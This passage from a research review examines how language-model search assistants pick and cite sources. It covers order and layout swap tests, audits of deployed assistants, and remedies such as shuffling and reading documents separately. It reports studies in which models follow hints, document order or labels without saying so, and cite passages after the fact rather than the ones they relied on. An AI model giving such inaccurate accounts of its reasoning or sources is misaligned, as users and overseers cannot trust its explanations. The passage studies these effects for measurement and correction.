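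Selvam and Ghosh used real pages and real searches. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They fixed the facts that a good answer to each question should include, before any search took place.
2. An agent based on GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions. Each search returned five results, and the agent came across a median of 12 different documents per question.
3. Another model, Grok 4.3, looked for exact quotations in each document that supported the required facts.
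4. For each question, software selected two documents from the same search that supported the same fact. It did not use their ranks or whether the agent had cited them.
5. One document in each pair became the target and the other its competitor. The researchers changed the order of the two or the target's text, kept the rest of the conversation fixed, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again.

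This produced 113 pairs. Each had four versions, with the target above or below its competitor and written as prose or as structured text, giving 452 answers. A human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the pairs. In the other ten, the documents covered the same topic but did not support the same fact. Some questions concerned the same fact, so the analysis combines the pairs into 89 independent groups.

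In the original searches, the citation rate fell from 85.1% at rank 1 to 66.0%, 54.0%, 49.8% and 42.8% at ranks 2 to 5. In the main swap test, the higher position added 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9). This was one of 16 secondary tests, and correcting for this raised the p-value from 0.035 to 0.350, which is not significant. In 56 further pairs with their original text, the effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to 5.4). A true effect of 1 to 5 points would fit both intervals, so order may still matter a little.

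Selvam and Ghosh describe the 42.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 5 as five times as large as the 7.9-point effect of swapping. That comparison is not quite fair, because the average swap moved a document by only two places. For example, 17 pairs were at ranks 1 and 2, where the observed rates differ by 19.1 points, and 13 were at ranks 3 and 4, where they differ by 4.2. Applying the observed rates to the ranks of all 113 pairs gives an average gap of about 20 points, which is still more than twice the effect of swapping.

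Swapping sources that are further apart may have a larger effect. The effect was −3.3 points for sources one place apart, about 13 for two or three places, and 30 for four places. It was 16 points when the higher place was rank 1. However, only ten pairs were four places apart, so the interval for that estimate runs from 0 to 60, and among the 56 additional pairs, the nine that were four places apart showed no effect.

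One result about order survived correction. The structured target received 48.4% of the citations to either document in its pair when it was placed above the other document, and 37.9% when it was placed below. This covers only the 72 groups in which answers cited at least one of the two documents in both orders. Selvam and Ghosh treat the result as descriptive because the answers determined which groups were included.

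### More citations for structured text

For the layout test, Grok 4.3 rewrote each target twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. Both versions had to make the same claims and be similar in length.

The structured version received half a citation more per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.69. The interval for this difference was 0.20 to 0.84, and the difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.033). The answers did not contain more citations in total, and the competitor lost almost none, so the extra citations may have been at the expense of other documents, although the data are not clear on this.

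GPT-5.4 cited the target at all 4.5 points more often with structured text, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so this primary test was inconclusive. Citation was more common with structured text in 18 of the 89 groups, less common in 10, and unchanged in 61. With 89 groups, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more, so it doesn't show that structure has no effect on whether the target is cited.

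In one case, two pages from the US State Department both explained that some countries require a passport to be valid for six more months. GPT-5.4 cited the competing page in all four versions. It cited the target page three or four times when that page's text was structured and never when it was prose. Most pairs showed a much smaller difference. For the engineer's report, a more typical result would be three citations instead of two or three, in an answer that would have cited it anyway.

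The two versions also differed in wording, so Selvam and Ghosh ran another test that changed only the layout, putting each sentence of the prose version on its own line as a list item. Across all 113 pairs, GPT-5.4 cited the list version 6.7 points more often, with an interval from 1.1 to 12.4. But in the 30 groups they ran twice, the effect was −1.7 points the first time and −8.3 the second. Because the effect changed direction, it doesn't justify advising anyone to use lists. The test also doesn't cover headings or tables, which could be responsible for the 0.50 extra citations.

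Evidence from other models is limited. When Grok 4.3 wrote the answers for a smaller set of pairs, only 44.7% of its first attempts followed the required citation format. Structured text raised its citation incidence by 5.6 points after requests to correct the format, and by 0.9 points without them.

### How much a single answer can show

Selvam and Ghosh measured decoding noise by repeating 120 of the 452 trials with unchanged input. Even at a temperature of 0.2, 15% of citation decisions flipped and the number of citations changed in 38% of the trials.

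The 120 trials covered 30 groups, each with two estimates of the effect of structure on citation incidence. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the estimates for group *g*, the variance due to noise is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{2\cdot 30}\sum_{g=1}^{30}(e_{g1}-e_{g2})^2$$

The sum is halved because the difference between two noisy estimates has twice the variance of one. The result was 0.050, while the total variance of estimates from a single set of answers was 0.112. Noise therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation, and real differences between the groups accounted for the rest.

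By these figures, adding questions improves precision more than repeating them does. Generating each answer four times reduces the noise variance to a quarter and the total variance from 0.112 to about 0.075, which makes the standard error 18% smaller. Doubling the number of independent questions makes it 29% smaller and requires half as many generated answers. Repetition is more useful for finding out whether a particular page's citation is stable, since adding questions doesn't test that.

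In the 30 repeated groups, the average effect was 0.54 extra citations in the first run and 0.55 in the second, but the effects in individual groups were inconsistent, with a correlation of only 0.26 between runs. A publisher who rewrites one page and checks one answer would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rewrite worked.

### Why both experiments can be right

Two other studies have set-ups that fall between these experiments. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models about five to ten documents and measured how early the answer cited a chosen document. With GPT-4o mini, moving a product description to the front of the context moved its citation up by 2.77 places on average, while the best of ten ways to edit the text moved it up by 0.36. For ordinary web questions, the figures were 0.87 and 0.10. Order had smaller but still significant effects with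 Claude 3.5 Haiku, which, like GPT-4o mini, is now an old model.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used newer models. For each of 100 questions, they presented eight real sources in eight different orders to compare the same source in different positions. GPT-5.4 nano cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited a source in 57% to 59% of answers, whatever the source's position.

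| Experiment | Documents | Outcome | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | 2, with the same facts | Which one the answer cites first | Nearly always the first |
| Puerto and colleagues | About 5 to 10 | How early the answer cites it | Up to 2.77 places earlier |
| Chen and Koudas, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | Whether the answer cites it | 17.6 points (15.1 to 20.3) between first and last |
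| Chen and Koudas, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8 | Whether the answer cites it | −0.4 points (−2.3 to 1.6) between first and last |
| Selvam and Ghosh, GPT-5.4 | Median of 12 | Whether the answer cites it | 7.9 and 0.0 points for a move of about two places |

The number of citations in an answer probably explains much of the difference. When a model cites only one of two equivalent sources, it has to choose between them, and order is an obvious way to choose. The answers in Selvam and Ghosh's searches had a median of 29 citations to six different documents, so GPT-5.4 could cite both the blog and the report. Their instructions required a citation for every factual claim, so such ties matter less than they would in an assistant that cites two or three pages.

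The results also depend on how citation is measured. A model that works through its sources in order will cite the first one first, even if it cites them all. Selvam and Ghosh also recorded which document in each pair the answer cited first. When the target was prose, the effect of order on this measure had a p-value of 0.006 before correction and 0.076 after it, which is stronger evidence than they found for an effect on whether a document was cited at all. A source that comes first is not necessarily cited many times. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* found that sources appearing earlier in an answer tended to support more of its paragraphs, but the correlation was only about 0.30.

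The same two differences could explain the disagreement about layout. Vishwakarma and colleagues recorded only a single winning source, and order may have decided which one it was before layout could matter. When a model distributes dozens of citations, a slight preference for structured text can show up as a difference of half a citation.

Real pages also rarely contain exactly the same information. The blog and the report both give 2021, but one has photographs and the other has a record of the repairs, so the answer may need one of them for another reason. Order then has less influence on which source is cited. Similarly, Cuconasu and colleagues found that order had little effect on accuracy with real search results.

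None of this explains why GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behaved so differently when the kind of source and the outcome measured were the same, so some of the disagreement must come from the models themselves. To separate these causes, researchers could start with two equivalent documents, add real ones a few at a time, and record all three outcomes with several models, which no study has done yet.

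### Citation rates in deployed assistants

Audits of commercial services show which sources people see, though like search logs they can't isolate the effect of order. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to GPT-5.4 nano through OpenAI's API, which returns the ranked list of pages the model's searches found. On average, the model retrieved 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at rank 1, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20.

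These rates are far below the 85.1% and 42.8% in Selvam and Ghosh's data, largely because the answers contained fewer citations. The controlled test with eight sources suggests that order causes part of the decline. But the original ranking still predicted citations when Chen and Koudas randomised the order, so higher-ranked pages also had other advantages.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants. They also sent the same prompts to newer models through the developers' APIs. The table shows the share of retrieved pages that the answers cited. The API figures cover about 130 prompts for which every model searched the web.

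| Service | Donated conversations | API, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.3% | 10.7% (GPT-5.3) |
| Claude | 19.9% | 31.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Grok | 1.8% | 24.4% (Grok 4.3) |
| DeepSeek | 34.1% | – |

The difference for Grok is a reason not to treat a citation rate as a fixed property of a model. The donated conversations involved older versions, other questions and each company's instructions for its own app, any of which could change how often an assistant cites what it retrieves. An assistant with a low rate may also have used pages it didn't cite, because Amani and colleagues found claims in the answers that only uncited pages supported.

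The services also draw on different websites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results in ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's, and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit of more than 366,000 citations, which also found that systems from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google cited different sources. Such differences can arise before a model reads anything, so a list of an assistant's most-cited websites reflects its search engine as much as its model.

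The assistants tended to cite the retrieved pages that were on more popular websites. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but they used the Tranco ranking, which measures popularity. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* compared six AI search services with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries in 2025, and found that five of the six cited less popular websites on average than Google listed. Both findings can be true, since an assistant can choose the most popular sites from a set that is less popular overall than Google's.

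The same audit found that when an AI service cited a website that also appeared in a traditional engine's results, the website was most often at the top of those results. The model may never have received that list, so the pattern may not reflect a preference for the first result. In Chen and Koudas's data, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT's search retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. A website that ranks first on Google is probably relevant and well known, which would help it in any search engine.

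### Layout and the websites that use it

Audits can also overstate the importance of layout. Chen and Koudas collected 396,188 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Across all websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations, and pages with a summary box had 20.9% more. When they compared only pages from the same website, pages with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations and pages with a summary box had 6.9% more, and neither difference was significant.

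The first comparison is misleading because websites that get many citations for other reasons also use these features more. Question blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. Headings, lists and tables had no reliable effect within websites either. Pages did get more citations when their title and best-matching paragraph more closely resembled the questions, with an increase of 14% to 16% for each standard deviation of similarity.

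These results are compatible with the extra half citation that structured text gained in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, because Chen and Koudas counted each page at most once per answer. Their data can't show whether an answer cited a structured page three times instead of two. The data are also observational, and pages on the same website can differ in unmeasured ways. The researchers run the platform that collected the answers. The questions concern organisations that use it, so questions on other subjects may give different results.

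Citations also change quickly. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model the same question twice on one day, only 15% of the pages cited in either answer appeared in both. They also measured how much of the variation in citations between pages of the same website persisted from one two-week window to a later one. For ChatGPT, 40% persisted after two weeks and 14% after ten. A list of the pages an assistant favours can therefore be largely out of date within a few months, even if the model stays the same.

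## Whether models notice or report these preferences

An assistant's stated reason for citing a source may not explain its choice, even if the reason is sensible. If a publisher asks an assistant why it cited the engineer's report and not the walker's blog, it might reply that official records are more reliable than blogs. But the report may also have come first in the list, which could have influenced the choice.

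A preference operates without deliberate choice if it meets three conditions:

1. Changing the feature changes the output.
2. The reasons the model gives do not mention the feature.
3. The model would not accept the feature as a good reason if someone asked.

Each condition concerns what a model writes in response to an input, so researchers can test all three without claiming anything about the model's experience or intent. A model meets only the first condition if it gives the county engineer more weight than a travel site, discloses this and would defend the choice.

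### How to test each condition

A swap test covers the first condition. When the outcome is a yes or no, researchers can use McNemar's test, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, do. It looks only at the pairs in which the outcome flipped:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions like the one about the bridge, once with the wrong page first and once with it second. It gives the wrong answer only when that page is first on *b* = 30 questions, and only when it is second on *c* = 10. Then (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) = 400/40 = 10, and a value at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. Decoding noise also flips answers, but about equally in both directions, so it doesn't create a difference between *b* and *c*.

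For the second condition, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check whether the written reasoning in the flipped pairs cited the feature as a reason. They call a bias "unverbalized" if the reasoning cited the feature in at most 30% of those pairs. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it doesn't. On 100 samples that two people also labelled, the checking model was right 84% of the time. Most of its errors were finding mentions that the people did not, so the method is more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one falsely.

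The third condition gets less attention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) comes close to testing it. The researchers showed models their own reasoning in a separate chat session and asked whether any step was clearly illogical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed an error, while Qwen 72B did so in three of ten. But Claude also flagged 40 questions without a confirmed error, out of 69 in total, so a flag from Claude is weak evidence that a particular step is illogical.

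A similar test for document order could show the model both answers to the bridge question in a fresh session and ask whether the order of the pages justifies the difference. It would need a control in which the answer changed for a good reason, to check that the model doesn't object to every change.

### Biases missing from the written reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer. Biased inputs lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across the tests.

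Those models are long out of date. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined the same question in models trained to reason at length. It put hints about the answer in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hints that changed an answer. The models mentioned them less than half the time, according to Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026).

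The result also depends on which text the researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. The first figure in the table is the total minus the other three.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
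| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer in only about a third. A user who reads only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint, so neither study gives a typical rate for reasoning models.

Hints are also easier to mention than rank or format, because they are statements in the prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues studied how less obvious features affected seven models' decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed features that might matter, and software created pairs of applications that differed in one of them. Two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications with a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, usually without citing tone as a reason. This resembles the wording preferences that affect models'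 use of retrieved documents, but the text in this study came from an applicant.

In one loan application, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its reasoning, the model treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

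That percentage may overstate how often the reasoning omitted the cause of a flip. The researchers generated one response per version, so decoding noise caused some of the flips, and those involved no effect of religion to report. The published effect and p-value imply about 350 flips among the 2,500 applications, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. If all 130 were noise, another 130 in the other direction probably were too, which would leave about 90 flips due to religion. In that extreme case, Claude could have cited religion in nearly half of the flips that religion caused.

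### The evidence closest to retrieval

No one seems to have published a direct test, in which researchers would ask a model why it chose one retrieved document over another, then swap the documents' ranks or formats to see whether the choice changed. The evidence that models leave these influences out of their explanations therefore comes from related tasks.

Some of those tasks use labels like the names and dates that accompany search results. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models compared two answers, each labelled with a date or a type of author. On one dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards answers labelled 2025 instead of 1950, and Gemini's by 4%. The models' explanations never mentioned the labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), two models did mention the dates, but their verdicts still shifted at rates of 37% and 32%.

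The judges in the 2026 study also favoured answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written. Tan and colleagues' question-answering models, given unlabelled passages, favoured the model-written ones. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that asking a model what it thinks of model-written text wouldn't reveal how it responds to the wording of such text.

Search results usually reach an agent through a tool, which may also affect whether the agent reports their influence. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in tool results such as emails and notes. In 74 of 75 comparisons, models were more likely to adopt the preference without mentioning it when the clue came through a tool. The median gap ranged from 4.6 points for a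 profile summary to 14.8 points for notes. However, these clues concerned the user's opinions, not a document's rank or format.

*Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a version with a methodological problem. Models often chose the original when the two were shown in one order but not in the other. When the more capable models chose the original, their explanations identified the real problem in over 86% of cases (92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6), so a model could give a sound reason for a choice that still depended on the order.

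A model's internal activity can contain information about whether order affects its choice. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of four judge models during a comparison in one order, to predict whether swapping the candidates would change the verdict. The classifiers did better than predictors based on other information from the same run. This doesn't establish that the judges noticed the effect of order. The classifiers may have detected that two candidates were hard to tell apart, and the judges may have no way to report that information. Attention isn't a reliable guide to these preferences either, since it failed to predict which format models would follow when documents disagreed.

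*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closest to the missing test by asking models which source they trust most. The models responded to descriptions that sounded methodologically careful, but replacing valid statistics with impossible ones changed the study's preference score by at most 0.03. This held for all four models compared, with and without extended reasoning.

### When longer reasoning helps

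The evidence on document order is more encouraging. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 questions in each of four languages. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one containing the answer was placed first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. Without extended reasoning, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions in English ranged from 6.8 points for a small Qwen3 model to 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Extended reasoning made accuracy more uniform across positions in two DeepSeek models, and Li and colleagues describe such models as almost immune to position bias.

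That conclusion goes too far for real search results. With 500 questions per position and 80% accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points between the best and worst of five independent scores. These scores come from the same questions, so the noise is smaller, but a two-point gap could still be mostly chance. Reasoning would then have little position bias to reduce. The other documents were also picked at random from the same dataset, and Hutter and colleagues found weaker position effects among unrelated passages than among distractors. Similar average scores across positions could also hide flips in individual answers, like those Paruchuri and colleagues counted.

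Reasoning might help by making a model compare documents before it answers. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning. Without it, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases and missed the most relevant document in another 27.7%. The remaining third had no clear explanation.

Reasoning helps less on other tasks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking for step-by-step reasoning increased position bias in three small models and reversed its direction in a fourth. The estimated bias for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.172 to 2.628. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges favoured the last option, though they resisted position effects better on factual questions than on questions about human preferences. This may be because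 a factual question gives the model something to check. Reasoning might therefore help more with finding the bridge's reopening date than with choosing the most charming footbridge.

Kraishan's experiment is a further reason not to expect reasoning to remove bias in general, though it didn't test order. Across 12,350 calls to models from four families, more reasoning did not reliably reduce any of six biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Asking models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five test items, although the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Drawing attention to a specific influence may work better than extra reasoning, but an instruction to ignore document order had almost no effect on Chu and colleagues' small model.

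Comparing responses that happened to have short or long reasoning can also be misleading. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 was less biased when it reasoned longer on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that conflicted with their values, and that first estimate could also explain the lower bias. A fair test has to vary the reasoning setting on the same questions. Order can also affect reasoning length, since several models in *Tampered ML* reasoned longer when the original design came second.

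### Why a citation doesn't prove reliance

A citation is a kind of explanation, because it suggests where a statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model that learned the Tarn Hollow date in training could write 2021 without using the engineer's report, then cite the report because it contains the same year. Wallat and colleagues call this kind of correct but unfaithful citation post-rationalization.

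They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters designed for RAG:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

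It did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B. They added four words to a relevant, uncited passage and compared the model's citations with and without them. The added words moved the citation in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 2.9% on one based on web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

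The comparison without the added words matters most for passages that the model already cites. Khan and Bhuyan chose such passages, so the model cited them in 100% of its answers without the added words. With the added words, it cited them somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers, which would look like a large effect without the comparison. Counting only citations for the relevant claim gave an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues also tried to match citations to specific statements, but they had no comparison without the added words, so their 55% figure is hard to interpret.

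Training search agents to answer correctly doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, regardless of whether the citations were faithful. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web dataset.

Neither experiment measures what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may have used the Heath Ledger article before the researchers changed the other passage. And since the altered passage contains the added words, citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. Still, the experiments show that a few matching words can move a citation away from a passage that supports the claim much better.

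van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model with a relevant document and then an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other to find out which parts affected citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same person, place or thing. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the parts that encouraged citation by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. In this model, citing was therefore partly separate from answering, though most of the analysis used very short documents and simple questions.

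### Preferences that models can state

Not every preference is hidden or accidental. Schuster and colleagues found that models' choices between types of source stayed consistent when they reworded the instruction. Every model that preferred A to B and B to C still preferred A to C, and ten of the 13 models kept the same overall ranking. Consistency alone doesn't make a preference deliberate, but trusting a government agency over an unknown social media user is reasonable, and easier to defend than trusting the user because the same table appeared twice.

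Such reasons can also outweigh order. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Fitch gave Google's Gemma 4 two conflicting documents and found that how a source was framed, for example as an official guideline, had four times the effect of order. Gemma still favoured the first document, and that preference varied in strength at least fivefold with the wording. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that the first documents influenced answers most when the documents were in ranked order, but that influence spread evenly across positions after shuffling. Its prompts were short and told the models that the documents were ranked, so giving more weight to the first ones could have been a sensible use of rank.

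Some models also disclose much more than others. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes cited such features in an applicant's favour and sometimes dismissed them as irrelevant.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Some explanations in *Tampered ML* make this plausible because they identified the real flaw, which could have contributed to the choice along with the order.

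An order effect is a difference between runs, and even a model's fullest explanation of its reasons describes only one run. The model has no record of what it would have answered with the pages in another order, so its explanation can't replace a swap test. An explanation that it chose the travel site because the site came first is a useful lead, but even if the explanation is that the page gave a specific date, the developer still has to move the page and run the question again.

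## Checks that can be run while answering

A developer who moves the travel site and asks the bridge question again learns whether order affected the answer, but this swap test doesn't correct the effect. Merging duplicate pages may reduce a bias even if nobody has measured it. Measuring first is worthwhile because some remedies multiply the number of model calls and others can introduce a bias of their own.

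Anyone who can control what enters the context and call the model more than once can take the steps below. Unlike training or changes to attention, they don't require access to the model's weights.

### A swap test on 100 questions

Suppose a developer has 100 questions, each with two documents, A and B, that give different answers. The model answers every question once with A first and once with B first.

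| Pattern across the two orders | Questions | Answer with A first | Answer with B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A both times | 55 | A | A |
| Follows B both times | 20 | B | B |
| Follows whichever is first | 20 | A | B |
| Follows whichever is last | 5 | B | A |

The model follows A on 55 + 20 = 75 questions when A is first, and on 55 + 5 = 60 when A is second, so the order effect is 15 percentage points. The questions with consistent answers cancel out, which leaves

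$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{F - L}{N} = \frac{20 - 5}{100} = 0.15$$

where *F* is the number of questions on which the model follows the first document, *L* is the number on which it follows the last, and *N* is the total. McNemar's test gives (20 − 5)²/25 = 9, and chance alone would produce a value that large about three times in 1,000. An approximate 95% interval for the effect runs from 6 to 24 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

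A much smaller test could miss it. Anthropic started testing its research agents with about 20 queries, which worked because early changes had very large effects. With 20 questions in the same proportions as above, four answers would follow the first document and one would follow the last. Chance could easily produce that split.

Decoding noise also makes answers change between the two runs, but it doesn't favour either position. Suppose order has no effect and the model gives A's answer with probability *p* each time. The chance that it follows the first document in both runs is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as the chance that it follows the last in both. If *p* is 0.9 for every question, noise changes the answer on about 18 of 100 questions, with about nine in each inconsistent group, and the expected gap between the groups is zero.

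Repeated runs are still necessary. Noise affects the two groups equally only on average, and the gap between them can't be used to work out how many changes order caused. In the example, all five changes in the "last" group could be noise. About five of the 20 in the "first" group would then probably be noise too, leaving 15 caused by order. But the model might instead favour the last document on those five questions.

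Running the same order twice helps show whether noise or order changed the answers. If about ten answers differ between the identical runs, noise can explain about ten of the 25 changes. Order probably caused all 25 if the answers almost never differ. Repeats matter even more when judging a single question, since Selvam and Ghosh saw 15% of citation decisions flip with unchanged input.

The test doesn't show whether A or B is right, or why the model follows A more often overall. A might contain better evidence, or it might just be written in prose.

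### Longer lists and other features

Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as a list gets longer. Song and colleagues instead rotated the list, moving the first result to the end before each new run, so ten results need only ten runs. A developer can then compare how often an agent selects two different results when each is, say, fourth.

Rotation keeps most neighbours together. If the walker's blog comes just before the engineer's report, it does so in every rotation except the one that puts the report first and the blog last. Rotations can therefore miss effects that depend on which document comes just before another, and adding a few random orders would help to catch them.

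The same approach works for source names. Song and colleagues gave agents the same results in three versions. The first was the original, the second hid the web addresses and masked the sites' names in titles and text, and the third restored only the addresses. A developer can use these versions to test whether an agent's choice depends on the address, the name in the text or neither.

### Shuffling and combining answers

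If order affects a model's output, one remedy is to use several orders and combine the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, did this for ranking tasks and called the method permutation self-consistency:

1. The software shuffles the list, keeping the instructions the same.
2. The model ranks the shuffled list.
3. The software repeats this, 20 times in the main experiments.
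4. It returns the ranking that disagrees least with all the others.

The last step uses the Kendall tau distance *d*, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\hat{\sigma}_i,\sigma)$$

Here the σ̂ᵢ are the model's *m* rankings and σ̄ is the combined one. Suppose three runs rank the bridge pages as report–blog–travel site, blog–report–travel site and report–travel site–blog. The first ranking differs from each of the others in the order of one pair, so its total distance is two. Every other ranking has a larger total, so the method returns the first.

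When GPT-4 ranked 20 passages in a single call, combining 20 runs raised its score on one set of web searches from 60.88 to 64.88. GPT-3.5's score rose only from 60.95 to 61.49. Scores rose in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but fell slightly for RankVicuna with a strong retriever. RankVicuna's developers had trained it on shuffled lists, so it had less order bias to remove.

The method requires 20 times as many calls, although they can run in parallel. On average, five runs gave 67% of the benefit of 20 runs, and Tang and colleagues found little gain beyond five to ten.

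Answering a question usually calls for a vote instead of a combined ranking, but with only two documents, the vote ties whenever the two orders give different answers. In the swap test above, the 25 inconsistent questions would each get one vote for A and one for B. If A were always right, accuracy would be 75% with A first and 60% with A second, or 67.5% on average. Voting and tossing a coin for each tie would also give 67.5%, which is the 55% of questions where both orders favor A plus half of the 25% that tie. However, the vote shows the developer which 25 questions need more evidence.

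Longer lists allow more votes, which make the answer the model gives in most orders more likely to win. If a model is right in 70% of the possible orders for a question, and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a majority of five random orders is right about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% if the model is right in only 30% of orders. Voting also doesn't correct preferences that don't depend on order. If the model favors a travel site because it repeats the question's wording, the site has that advantage in every shuffle.

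Newer tests of shuffling involve related tasks rather than questions about retrieved documents. *Hearing the Order* (2025) shuffled the answer options given to models that process audio and took a majority vote across the resulting answers. Rotating the options improved accuracy, and using all possible orders improved it further. Using every order is more practical for four options, which have only 24 orders, than for ten documents.

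Combining several orders doesn't guarantee a stable result. *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026) used shuffling to choose among candidate database queries and measured consistency, which is how often the method picked the same candidate when the starting order changed. Shuffling the whole list gave a consistency of 23.04%, and shuffling within groups gave 29.04%. A tie-breaking step raised this to 33.17%, but the method's choice was both consistent and correct only 22.63% of the time.

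A correction that needs less computation may work for rerankers. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) estimates a reranker's preference for each position from a dummy input without real content, then adjusts the reranker's probabilities accordingly. On a small Qwen3 model, this matched or beat ten shuffled passes with one extra pass. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which a developer using a commercial model may not have.

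For ordinary question answering, a single random order is a reasonable default, since Cuconasu and colleagues found almost no fixed order that reliably beat it.

### Reading each document alone

A model that reads only one document can't prefer it for its place in a list. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system called MADAM-RAG around this idea:

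1. A separate copy of the model answers the question from each document without access to the others.
2. Another call, the aggregator, compares these answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each copy receives that summary and may revise its answer.
4. The process stops when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds.

For the bridge question, the first step would produce 2019 from the travel site, 2021 from the blog and the report, and nothing from the café page.

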